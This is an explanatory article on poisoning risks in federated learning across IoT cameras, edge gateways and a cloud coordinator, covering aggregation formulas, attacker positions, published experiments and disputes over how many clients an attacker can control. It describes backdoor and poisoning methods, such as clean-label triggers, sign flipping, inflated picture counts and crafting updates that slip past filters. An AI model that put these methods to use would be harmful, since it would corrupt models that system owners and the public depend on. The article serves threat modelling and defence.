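# Security risks in AI systems trained across IoT devices, edge nodes and the cloud

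## How a model is trained across devices, edge nodes and the cloud

In most machine learning projects, one organisation gathers the records in one place before training begins. In partitioned training, the records, the features or the layers of one model stay divided among machines that do not share their raw data. The best-known form, federated learning, divides the records. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends back only an update, meaning a change to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and developed it for phones, which hold passwords and private photographs. Engineers have since applied it to hospitals, banks and the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of sensors, cameras and appliances with a network connection.

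Keeping the data separate helps privacy but limits what anyone can find out about the training afterwards. Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training, through the records or the updates, so that the finished model misbehaves. Detection means establishing that poisoning has happened or is happening, and attribution means establishing which client, device, component or person caused it.

The example throughout is an invented security company that runs 10,000 cameras at its customers' sites. Each group of 100 cameras connects to a gateway, a small computer on or near the site. The 100 gateways connect to one coordinator, a server in the cloud. Together these machines train one shared model to recognise intruders. Guards confirm or dismiss each alarm, and their answers are used to label the pictures.

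### Training in one place

If all the cameras sent their pictures to the company's own data centre, one owner would hold the records, the training code and the logs. The work might still run on many processors at once, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that the owner can shuffle the data freely among them, and any processor can read any part of it. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a system usually sits inside one administrative domain, whereas federated clients are often only partly trusted.

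All the evidence is in one building, so if the finished model made a strange mistake, the company could open the pictures from any camera, look up which training steps used them, and train again without them. This is laborious and works only if somebody kept the logs. A company can also own millions of pictures that no employee has ever looked at.

### One round of federated learning

In the federated version the pictures stay on the cameras. Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues break into five steps:

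1. The coordinator selects the clients for this round. Phone systems typically pick between 50 and 5,000 devices, and a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The cameras run on mains power, so in the example all 10,000 take part every time.
2. Each selected client downloads the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own records. The program compares the model's answers with the labels, works out how to shift every parameter so as to reduce the error, takes a small step that way, and repeats.
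4. The coordinator collects the updates and combines them, possibly leaving out clients that respond too slowly.
5. The coordinator applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The formula for step 4 is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted average, under the name Federated Averaging. Let wₜ be the model's parameters at the start of round t, Δₖ the update from client k, nₖ the number of records on that client, and n the number of records on all the participating clients together. Then

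wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

A client with twice as many records gets twice the weight. For example, if three cameras have 600, 300 and 100 pictures, and their updates would move one parameter by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.4, the shared parameter moves by 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.11. In a fleet of 10,000 cameras with equal amounts of data, each update counts for one ten-thousandth of the result. The coordinator cannot count the pictures itself, so each camera reports its own count, nₖ.

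(The original algorithm averages the clients' new parameters instead of their changes. Since the weights add up to one and every client starts from the same model, the result is identical.)

A client can take many training steps on its own data and combine them into one update. McMahan and colleagues tested this with a next-word model trained on posts from over 500,000 authors, treating each author as a client and drawing 200 per round. The model needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy when each client computed a single step per round, but only 35 when each client took many steps before reporting. Needing fewer rounds makes the method practical over slow connections. It also means that the coordinator receives the net result of many steps, not the data used to compute it.

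According to Avent and colleagues, training a model on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The devices do not use the half-trained model. In the example, the cameras keep running last month's intruder model until the new one is ready. Engineers evaluate the candidate models on standard datasets or on clients held back from training, and then release the chosen one in stages.

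### What the gateways pass on

Sending 10,000 updates to the cloud in every round uses a lot of bandwidth. The larger digit-recognition model in the 2016 experiments had about 1.7 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one update is roughly 6.7 megabytes, so the fleet would send about 67 gigabytes per round. A tier of edge nodes can cut the data sent to the cloud by a factor of 100.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning*, worked out how to average in two stages. Each gateway first averages its own cameras. If Nⱼ is the number of pictures on all the cameras of gateway j, the gateway computes

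Gⱼ = Σₖ (nₖ / Nⱼ) Δₖ

over its 100 cameras and sends Gⱼ upward together with Nⱼ. The coordinator then computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σⱼ (Nⱼ / n) Gⱼ

over the 100 gateways. Putting the first formula into the second makes Nⱼ cancel, which leaves exactly the average that the coordinator would have computed from the cameras directly. The model loses nothing. But the coordinator now receives 100 gateway totals instead of 10,000 camera updates, and it cannot work backwards from a total to the 100 numbers that went into it.

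Gateways can also average their cameras' updates several times before reporting to the cloud. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the cameras train for a set number of steps, then the gateway averages their models and sends the result back. The cloud averages the gateways' models after several such cycles. With five cycles per cloud round, the 100 messages that reach the coordinator combine 50,000 camera updates. The result no longer equals the flat average, because each gateway's model has drifted towards its own cameras' data. Based on their analysis, Liu and colleagues favour frequent averaging at the gateway for a fixed amount of local training between cloud rounds, because it limits this drift.

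A gateway doesn't have to average the updates it receives. It can buffer them and forward them one by one, in which case the coordinator still has all 10,000 individual updates unless secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides everything except their sum. A gateway that does average can also keep copies of what it received. Federated learning systems tend not to keep updates. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store them after use and held that they should be short-lived to protect privacy.

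Real networks can be more complex than the example, in which each camera has exactly one gateway. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes city networks in which the coverage areas of edge servers overlap, so one device may connect to several servers. Regional servers in these networks pass their results to another tier before the cloud.

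### Why the cameras' data differ

A data centre can shuffle its records so that every processor works on a representative sample of the whole. Such samples are called independent and identically distributed, or IID. Each camera films only what happens in front of it, so the distribution of local data differs from client to client. Such data are called non-IID.

Avent and colleagues sort these differences by what varies. Some cameras work mostly at night and produce grainy infrared pictures, while indoor cameras film under steady artificial light. A person gets the same label in both but looks very different. Other cameras overlook footpaths and stairwells and never record a lorry, so that category is missing from their data. Labels can also differ between sites. A figure crossing a warehouse floor at 3 a.m. may be an intruder at one site and a night-shift worker at another, so two guards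 will label nearly the same picture in opposite ways. Finally, the amount of data varies, and a camera at a busy loading dock may record a thousand times as many events as one in a storeroom.

Updates from honest devices therefore differ. A stairwell camera's update, for example, fits the model more closely to stairwells. The effect on training speed depends on the kind of difference. McMahan and colleagues divided 60,000 handwritten digits among 100 clients, once after shuffling and once so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. With a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, the shuffled version needed at best 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, and the two-digit version 173. In a second experiment, the model learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and each client held the lines of one speaking role. The roles differ in style and length, but training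 took only 41 rounds with this natural division, compared with 192 when the data was shuffled and balanced, perhaps because a few long roles gave some clients a lot to learn from.

Researchers usually create non-IID data artificially, by splitting an ordinary dataset's categories unevenly among simulated clients. Avent and colleagues warned in 2019 that this mainly captures differences in labels, and that how real clients differ was still an open question. Results from such simulations may not hold for cameras that differ in lighting, angle and season at the same time.

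Gateways add a second level of variation. If each gateway serves one building, its cameras share that building's lighting and traffic, so the gateway totals also differ from one another. Liu and colleagues measure how far a client departs from its edge server and, separately, how far an edge server departs from the whole. A gateway with a mixture of indoor, outdoor and night cameras would send a total close to the fleet's average, even though the individual cameras would differ as much as before.

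### Many devices or a few organisations

The word "client" covers a doorbell and a university hospital. Practitioners therefore distinguish cross-device training, among very many weakly vetted devices, from cross-silo training, among a few identified organisations. Avent and colleagues compare both with training in a data centre:

| | Data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Processors of one owner | Organisations, such as hospitals or banks | Phones or IoT devices |
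| Typical number | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Availability | Almost always | Almost always | A fraction at any one time |
| Identity | System can address each client by name | System can address each client by name | System uses no client identifiers |
| Participation | Can join every round | Can join every round | Usually once per model |

The participant numbers are approximate. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations in a cross-silo project, and treats cross-silo and cross-device training as only two of many settings. It also notes that in cross-device training the server has little control over which clients it reaches. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes cross-device systems in which each round has a fixed length, and clients that take too long to train or upload miss the round.

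The camera fleet is cross-device because its clients are individual devices that have not been vetted, although 10,000 cameras is small for a cross-device system. It resembles a cross-silo system in that the company could give each client a lasting identity, since the cameras stay where they were installed and have serial numbers. The company could then compare each camera's updates from round to round, which isn't possible for most clients in a phone system where they take part only once.

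Cross-device training always divides the data by records, but training can also be divided by features or by layers. In training by features, often called vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in the same town might. They exchange intermediate results instead of updates to a common model. In training by layers, or split learning, the client runs the first layers of the network on its own data and sends the output to a server, which runs the rest. The server then sends back the corrections the client needs to adjust its layers.

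### Systems in use in 2026

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the standard example of cross-device training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Gboard's earlier training system and the one that replaced it. In the earlier system, phones computed the model updates. Training a Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round, and only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point contributed. In the new production system, phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and sealed server hardware does the training, running programs that outsiders can inspect. Google still calls this federated learning under a broader definition it adopted in 2024, although it no longer meets the narrower definition, in which only updates leave the device.

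Cross-silo projects still use the older division of labour. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a service in which hospitals train models locally and send the parameters to a cloud in Germany, where the software company Apheris combines them into one model. Apheris also runs a network in which nine pharmaceutical companies collaborate on models for protein structure and other areas of structural biology. These descriptions come from the vendors, as of October 2026, and don't include how much the service is used.

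The evidence for cameras is thinner. Sherpa.ai's *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) tested the company's own platform on an existing dataset of drone images. The best small model was nearly as accurate as a centrally trained one, and scored 53% higher on a standard detection measure than a model trained on one drone's images alone. *FEDEXCHANGE* (2025) identifies two practical obstacles: edge devices often lack the capacity to train even a lightweight object detector, and somebody has to draw a box around every object in the training images. The example fleet is assumed to avoid both, with cameras powerful enough to train a detector and guards whose answers are good enough to use as labels.

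## Where an attacker can stand in a distributed training system

A threat model for a machine learning system needs to list the assets to protect, the possible adversaries, what each adversary can see and change, what they know, and what they want. Engineers write one before they choose defences because a defence that keeps outsiders out does not stop an employee who already has access.

Two public catalogues provide terms for these entries. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), sorts attackers' goals into three groups: making the model useless to everyone (availability), making it give the answers the attacker prefers (integrity), and extracting information about the model or its training data (privacy). The taxonomy also lists six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the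 source code, and the finished model's inputs. The others are the ability to query the model and a "label limit", which applies when the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (little or nothing), with grey-box cases in between.

In federated learning, an attacker who compromises a client can send malicious updates, which NIST counts as a form of control over the model. Model poisoning attacks change the model's parameters directly, and NIST says most of them were designed for federated learning.

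NIST leaves attacks on the underlying computers and networks to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, covers more of these attacks. Its 2026 version groups attacks under 16 tactics, such as gaining initial access, moving to other machines and stealing data. The entry point may be an edge device such as a sensor platform. The ATLAS entry for tampering with a model, *Poison AI Model*, includes any interference with the training process, so it covers a malicious federated update.

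### The list for a model trained in one place

Suppose the security company trained its intruder model in its own data centre. The assets would be the pictures, the guards' labels, the training code, the model and the logs. The adversaries might include a burglar who wants the cameras to ignore him, a dishonest employee, and a supplier of third-party software.

A malicious employee could change almost anything. A malicious supplier controls source code and can do damage with a small change. NIST cites an attack that tampers only with the random numbers used in training and makes the model worse on categories the attacker chooses.

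The burglar has no access to the computers, but he can choose what the cameras film. If he walks past in a distinctive jacket every afternoon for a month, the guards will correctly label him harmless, and the model may learn that people in such jackets are harmless. He then wears the jacket on the night of the break-in. NIST calls this kind of attack clean-label because every label is correct, and notes that it usually takes more poisoned examples than an attack that also falsifies labels. Such a backdoor requires control over both the training data and the later inputs, and a person who can stand in front of a camera has some control over both. NIST also cites facial recognition experiments that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

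NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that strangers sent in. An intruder-detection model that the company retrains every month on whatever passes its cameras has the same weakness, whether the training happens in a data centre or on the cameras.

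### Six positions in the camera fleet

Moving the training onto the cameras adds assets to the list. Dang and colleagues count the updates, the aggregation rule, the clients' identities and the records of who communicated with whom among them. It also gives attackers more places to interfere. The table below assumes that gateways average their cameras' updates and that the company doesn't use secure aggregation. "Update channel" means the connection between the gateways and the coordinator, which carries updates to the coordinator and the new model and training program back to the gateways.

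| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of a camera | Where the camera points and how guards react | The pictures, and through them one camera's update | A guard, if the scene sets off an alarm |
| Camera firmware | One camera's pictures and labels, and every version of the shared model | That camera's data, training, picture count and update | The company, if it can verify firmware remotely; the gateway, if the update looks odd |
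| Local network at a site | Timing and size of messages; also their contents if nobody encrypts them | Delays and losses; also the contents if nobody authenticates them | The gateway, when a message fails its check; a lost message looks like a bad connection |
| Gateway | The updates of 100 cameras and every version of the model | Their total, their picture count, and the model they receive | Possibly nobody |
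| Update channel | As on the local network, but for gateway totals | As on the local network, but for 100 cameras at a time | The coordinator or the gateway, when a message fails its check |
| Coordinator | All gateway totals and every version of the model | The aggregation rule, the choice of clients, and the model and training program for the whole fleet | Company staff, if the server's logs are reliable |

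The scene in front of the camera is the easiest position for an attacker to reach. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* mentions two routes for bad data, a compromised supplier and a break-in to the system. The burglar in the jacket uses neither, although MITRE counts access to the physical environment where a system collects its data as a form of access to the model. This position also gives him the least influence, since he affects one camera at a time and the guards still set the labels.

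An attacker who controls a camera's firmware does not have that limit. They no longer need any pictures, because they can make the camera send whatever numbers they like. According to Dang and colleagues, IoT devices are exposed to this because their owners seldom patch them, their hardware isolates programs poorly, and an adversary can often physically reach or steal them. Whoever supplies the firmware for all 10,000 cameras has this control over every one of them.

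Encryption and authentication largely block attacks from the two network positions, but they protect messages only in transit. A message from a hacked camera still passes authentication because it does come from that camera.

### What the attacker gains from distributed training

Every client receives the current model during training, so an attacker who hacks a single camera in the fleet gets the model's structure, its parameters and the training program, but not the other cameras' pictures. NIST classes this combination as grey-box knowledge. The attacker can test a planned update on a private copy of the model before sending it. If the model were trained centrally, the attacker would have to break into the data centre to get it during training. Once training was over, a hacked camera would also give the attacker the model if it ran on the cameras.

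Clients also act repeatedly and can adapt. After each round, the attacker downloads the new model and tests whether the last update had any effect. If a filter seems to have blocked it, the attacker can send a less extreme one. According to NIST, determined attackers get past such filters by computing malicious updates that meet the filters' conditions. By contrast, an attacker who adds malicious images to a central dataset usually waits until the next release to learn whether the attack worked.

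Regular participation also helps a backdoor last. NIST reports that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part. This gives a phone system some protection, because its devices seldom return, but it doesn't protect the camera fleet, where the same devices take part regularly.

The third change is that the party combining the updates may be hostile. The company owns and physically secures the machine that adds up the results in the data centre, but in the fleet, 100 gateways outside the company's premises do much of the adding.

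### Hostile gateways and coordinators

A gateway's total counts for about 1% of each new model when all the cameras have equal amounts of data. To shift one shared parameter by 0.1, a hostile gateway would have to add 10 to that parameter's value in its total, since 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A single hacked camera would have to add 1,000 to the value in its update, which an honest gateway could easily detect.

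The gateway can also inflate its weight by overstating its picture count, because the coordinator has to rely on the count it reports. If 100 gateways hold N pictures each, and the hostile one reports 10N while the rest report N, its share of the result rises from 1% to 10/109, or about 9%. The company could cap the count it accepts from any gateway, but this would give too little weight to sites that really are busy.

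Dang and colleagues also name model substitution as a danger at gateways. All 100 cameras get their model through the gateway, so it can send them a different one. In the simplest version of the fleet, the coordinator's digital signature on the model would expose the swap. A signature would not help in Liu and colleagues' scheme, where the gateway itself produces the models its cameras receive between cloud rounds, so the coordinator cannot have signed them.

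One remedy is for the coordinator to spot-check the gateways' totals. Each camera signs its update, and after a gateway has sent its total, the coordinator occasionally requests the 100 signed updates behind it and repeats the sum. If the coordinator checks one round in 20 at random, a gateway that falsifies 60 totals has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of escaping every check. The gateway must keep the updates for a while, and the coordinator sees individual updates, which some systems are designed to prevent. A gateway that can forge its cameras' signatures would still pass the check.

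Threat models usually assume that the coordinator is trusted, honest-but-curious or partially compromised (Dang et al.). An honest-but-curious coordinator follows the procedure but studies what it receives to learn about the clients' data. Secure aggregation protects against this, but it also hides individual updates from anyone who wants to filter them. It doesn't stop a coordinator that departs from the procedure.

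Such a coordinator could add a backdoor after the last round without poisoning any update. It could also send one customer's cameras a weaker model, or change the training program that every camera downloads. NIST describes backdoors that an attacker builds into the model's structure, and notes that they apply when an organisation hands training to a more powerful party such as a cloud service. Each camera has only its own update and the resulting model, so it cannot recompute the average and would hold little evidence of tampering.

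### Experiments with hostile clients and edge servers

Alqattan and colleagues compared attacks from the two lower levels in a simulated city network. A hundred clients trained image classifiers on one of three standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The researchers divided the images unevenly to imitate non-IID data. They then trained the same classifier in four arrangements:

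- centrally, with all the images in one place
- in a flat federated system, with the clients reporting directly to the cloud
- in a three-level system, with 20 edge servers that each served five clients
- in a four-level system, with four more servers between the edge servers and the cloud

Every server used plain averaging with no filter, and the cloud server was always honest. Between one and ten clients or edge servers were hostile. Hostile clients either mislabelled their images or reversed the sign of every parameter they sent (sign flipping). Hostile edge servers used only sign flipping.

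| Attack | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random false labels | Clients | Ten hostile clients raised the error rate on digits by about 0.2 percentage points; the central model suffered more |
| False labels that plant a backdoor | Clients | Ordinary accuracy hardly changed; the backdoor worked most often in the central model, then in the four-level, three-level and flat systems |
| Sign flipping | Clients | Little effect, except on the flat system with ten hostile clients |
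| Sign flipping | Edge servers | In the three-level system, error rose by at most 0.4 points on digits and clothing; on colour photographs it rose by 3 to 4 points in both hierarchies |

Alqattan and colleagues conclude that a hierarchical system resists crude sabotage, because several rounds of averaging dilute it, but is more vulnerable to backdoors than a flat system. Backdoors were even more effective when the hostile clients were in areas covered by two edge servers. A defence called Neural Cleanse helped considerably. It lets the cloud server search the finished model for neurons that appear to serve a backdoor and repair them before release.

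The reassuring figure for hostile edge servers should be treated with caution because it is unclear how many servers were hostile. The paper gives the number as one, five and ten out of 20, but Alqattan (2025), in *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems*, a Newcastle University thesis that includes the same experiments, labels the results in per cent. If ten of 20 equally weighted servers reversed their signs, they would roughly cancel out the other ten, and the combined model should be close to useless. With two hostile servers, or 10%, the average would keep its direction and lose about a fifth of its size, so a small rise in errors would be plausible. The percentage reading is also problematic, since 1% of 20 servers is less than one server.

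Sign flipping is also one of the crudest attacks a hostile gateway could carry out. The experiments didn't test an edge server that plants a backdoor, which is the attack an intruder would prefer.

The frequency of averaging, rather than the number of levels, might explain the ranking for backdoors. The cloud averaged 20 times in every federated system, but the edge servers averaged 40 times in the three-level system and 120 times in the four-level one. A hostile client in the four-level system thus had about six times as many chances to send a poisoned update as one in the flat system. Alqattan's thesis suggests that frequent averaging speeds up training and strengthens targeted attacks. Separating the two effects would require giving every system the same number of client updates.

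The thesis then measured how clearly hostile edge servers stand out from honest ones. Alqattan combined four measures of how much two models differ (direction, distance, correlation and statistical divergence) into one score between 0 and 1. She computed it for every pair of the 20 edge servers in the first round and used an algorithm to sort the servers into two groups. Half the servers were hostile, either directly or because their clients were. In one pattern, the hostile servers filled two of the four regions. In the other, they were spread over three regions, two of which also contained honest servers.

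A silhouette score measures how distinct the two groups are, and a score near 1 means they are far apart. In the three-level system, the score was above 0.7 under every attack and between 0.36 and 0.55 without one. The four-level system did as well when the hostile servers filled whole regions. When they were spread out, the score fell to between 0.56 and 0.74, and some hostile servers were placed in the honest group. The same system scored 0.57 to 0.60 with no attacker present, so a company could not tell from a score of 0.6 whether it was under attack.

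The algorithm has practical problems even where it scores well. It always returns two unlabeled groups, and when half the servers are hostile, group size can't be used to identify the hostile one. The comparison also requires access to all 20 edge models, but in a four-level system the cloud receives only four regional averages.

Alqattan also found that the edge servers' models differed less on average during attacks than in clean training, because the hostile ones pulled in the same direction. An alarm triggered by rising disagreement would not have gone off. The attackers were fairly easy opponents, since they neither changed their methods over time nor worked together to avoid detection. The simulated network also never lost a message.

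Designers of defences for hierarchical systems disagree about whether to trust the gateway. Alqattan describes one scheme in which the edge server compares each client's model with its own previous model and drops clients that differ too much. This works only if the edge server is honest. Another scheme, RoHFL, is designed for vehicle networks and scores the trustworthiness of roadside units as well as vehicles, using averages computed further up the hierarchy. The 2026 survey by Dang and colleagues lists compromised gateways among the insider threats but also recommends screening for anomalies at gateways. A company that follows this advice needs a second check in case the gateway itself is compromised.

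### Do more parties mean more risk?

Alqattan and colleagues argue that a hierarchy's extra nodes give attackers more entry points than a flat system has. People often make the same argument about distributed training in general:

1. Every device, gateway or organisation that takes part gives an attacker another way in.
2. The more ways in there are, the likelier it is that an attacker gets through at least one.
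3. An attacker who gets through one of them can damage what all the parties share.
4. Therefore a system with more parties carries more risk.

Federated training adds fewer entry points than it seems to. The 10,000 cameras would exist in the central version too, and a hacked one could send false pictures to the data centre. The new entry points are the gateways, which combine the cameras' updates. Federated training also lets each camera send an update that need not be based on any picture.

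If break-ins are independent and each of m parties has a chance p of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 0.1% for a single data centre, about 10% for 100 gateways, and over 99.99% for 10,000 cameras. The company should therefore assume that an attacker controls at least one camera at any time.

The argument depends most on how much damage one breach can do, and the standard reply is persuasive here because partitioning removes the single store of raw data. A thief who breaks into one camera gets only that camera's pictures, while one who breaks into a data centre holding all the raw data gets everyone's. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists federated learning as a way to develop models across trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parties that need not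 trust each other. It accepts that spreading out the training data can reduce some risks.

Partitioning the data doesn't necessarily lower the expected loss. If every party has the same 0.1% chance of being breached each year, the central store loses the pictures of all 10,000 cameras once in a thousand years, which averages ten cameras' worth a year. The fleet also loses ten cameras' worth a year, in small thefts that most companies and customers would prefer to a rare catastrophe. But a camera on a wall is probably easier to breach than a guarded data centre. If its chance is 1%, the fleet loses ten times as much on average. If all the cameras share a firmware flaw, an attacker could also steal all their pictures at once. Partitioning doesn't make the pictures fully private either, since NIST warns that a finished model can reveal information about its training data even when the training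 kept that data confidential.

Keeping the pictures in 10,000 places protects the model much less than it protects the pictures, because every site shares one model and a backdoor in it reaches them all. A breached camera has only a small weight in the average, but that offers little protection under plain averaging, which doesn't limit the size of an update. With a firm limit, one camera could move the model by only a ten-thousandth of the permitted amount per round.

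The experiments don't support judging risk by the number of parties either. The centrally trained model, with the fewest parties, was the easiest to backdoor. Among the federated systems, backdoors worked best in the one with the most servers. Those servers were all honest, so they made backdoors more effective without giving attackers a way in, perhaps because they added rounds of averaging. The argument therefore holds for the shared model when nothing limits a single update, but not as a general rule. The company would learn more by asking how much each party could change the model alone, and who could check. The coordinator and the firmware supplier could change everything, and a gateway could shift the model much more easily than a camera could.

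### Where ordinary threat modelling breaks down

Engineers usually build a threat model by diagramming the system's components, marking the trust boundaries and assigning a control to each threat. Four assumptions behind this method are doubtful for the fleet.

It assumes a stable list of components, but cameras break, customers replace them, and a site may go offline for a week. Dang and colleagues also warn of Sybil clients, the many false identities that one attacker creates to gain influence. The company's register of serial numbers helps against these if nobody can copy a camera's credentials. A phone system without client identifiers has no such register.

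The company and its customers each control part of the system, although a single owner is supposed to be able to apply every control. The company owns the coordinator, but the cameras are on customers' walls and networks, and a customer may have the administrator's password. The company can ask for a firmware update but cannot always enforce it. Some customers may also be adversaries, such as one who wants the model to ignore what his own night shift is doing.

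The method also requires someone who can verify that each control works. In a data centre, an auditor can inspect the pictures and rerun the training. NIST describes a defence for such settings that tests each training example and leaves it out if including it lowers the model's accuracy. A camera could run the same test on its own pictures, but a hacked camera would report that it had done so even if it hadn't. The cameras cannot check the averaging, and the coordinator cannot inspect the pictures or, if gateways average the updates first, the individual updates. Each party therefore mostly has to trust that the others have applied their controls.

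Finally, a second filter may help less than engineers tend to expect. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of malicious updates should together miss only 1%. But if the company puts one filter at the gateways and another at the coordinator, the gateway averages each malicious update it misses with 99 honest ones. The coordinator's filter never examines the malicious update on its own and may miss nearly all of those that reach it, so the combined miss rate stays close to 10%. If the gateway is hostile, its filter contributes nothing, and the coordinator has to judge a total that the attacker chose.

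## How many devices an attacker can control

The compromised fraction is the share of clients that the attacker controls. Researchers have assumed values from 0.01% to 50%, and an attack that looks very damaging at the high end of that range can look harmless at the low end.

Plain averaging shows why. Suppose every camera has the same amount of data, every honest camera sends the update h, and the attacker's cameras, a fraction f of the fleet, all send a. The shared model then moves by

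(1 − f)h + fa

To stall training, the attacker needs this sum to be zero, so a must equal −((1 − f)/f)h. An attacker who controls one camera in 10,000 has to send an update 9,999 times as large as an honest one. The multiple falls to 99 with 1% of the cameras, about 2.3 with 30%, and 1 with half. A coordinator that sees individual updates can easily spot or shrink one that is 99 times the normal size, but one that is twice the normal size may pass for normal variation.

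Many robust aggregation rules compare the updates with one another and treat whatever most of them have in common as reliable, so they need an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) states this condition as f < n/2, where f here is the number of malicious clients and n is the total number of clients. If most clients are malicious, their behaviour looks normal to the server.

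### The sceptical case

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that most research had assumed far too many compromised clients. Leading attack papers assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients, and defence papers assumed up to 50%, typically in simulations with 50 to 100 clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean compromising about 250 million phones.

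The paper, two of whose authors worked at Google, classifies attackers by whether they can alter updates or only data, whether they can see the model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. Of the eight combinations, it treats two as practical:

- Data poisoning without access to the model. The attacker corrupts the local data once, before training starts, and never breaks into the device's software. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such an attacker could reach up to 0.1% of the clients.
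- Model poisoning with full access. The attacker breaks into devices, sees the current model whenever the server selects one of them, and sends crafted updates throughout training. Because this takes much more work, the limit is 0.01%.

These percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop, not from counts of infected devices. The argument supporting them is that controlling many devices is expensive. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent access to an existing botnet (a network of hacked devices under remote control), or hack a popular app. They would then have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach more than 10% of the clients,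 but would probably control the server as well.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted attacks, which try to lower the model's accuracy on everything. The introduction to the paper gives these results for plain averaging:

| Dataset | Clients | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
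| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With robust aggregation rules, including a simple limit on the size of each update, the same attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most losses stayed below one point even when the attacker controlled 1% of the clients. The paper concludes that federated learning is highly robust in practice and that defences that need little computation are enough.

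The evidence for plain averaging is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The results section reports different losses on FEMNIST, about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, which reverses the order of the two attacks. In addition, 0.01% of clients is a tenth of a client for CIFAR-10 and half a client for Purchase, and it is unclear how the simulation handled these fractions. Plain averaging is also hard to call robust after a fall from 83.4% to 73.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a commercial service.

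Their accuracy measure also favours the defender, because it scores each run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, a model-poisoning client can multiply its update by an enormous number and ruin the model the first time the server selects it. If this happens in round 300, the run's score is still the best accuracy it had reached by round 299. That is reasonable if the company saves old versions and can tell which one was best, but not if it releases the last one.

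Finally, the tests left out backdoors, so the paper's reassuring results don't cover the burglar who wants the cameras to ignore his jacket. The paper notes that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, although the same method does little as an untargeted attack.

### When the coordinator draws clients at random

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute plain averaging's robustness to client sampling. Their server picked only 25 or 50 clients per round, so most rounds included no compromised client. On FEMNIST, with 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 picked per round, the server would pick a compromised client about once every 200 rounds.

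The camera company doesn't have this protection, because all 10,000 cameras take part in every round. One hacked camera is 0.01% of the fleet, and it would take part in training from the first round.

Suppose the company instead drew 100 cameras at random each time, and the attacker controlled 100 of the 10,000. The chance that a round includes none of the attacker's cameras is

(9,900/10,000) × (9,899/9,999) × … × (9,801/9,901) ≈ 0.36

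so about 64% of rounds include at least one. Even an attacker with a single camera would have a 99% chance of taking part at least once in 500 rounds, and would do so about five times on average. Sampling delays the damage but seldom prevents it over a long training run.

The security of a majority-based rule also depends on how many cameras the coordinator draws each round. An attacker who controls 30% of the fleet gets a majority in roughly one round in 100,000 if the coordinator draws 100 cameras, but in about 5% of rounds if it draws only ten.

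### What later studies have upheld

*BadSampler* (2024) presents a new poisoning attack but agrees that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic settings. Its tests for production systems stay within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

The preprint *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* also largely supports the sceptics. Under practical conditions, with clients selected at random and devices that differed in data, speed and connection, several attacks that had seemed reliable became unstable or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. However, the preprint treats 1% to 10% malicious clients as practical, which is 10 to 100 times the 2022 limit for data poisoning and 100 to 1,000 times the limit for model poisoning. The simulation had only 100 clients, so an attacker could not control less than 1% of them.

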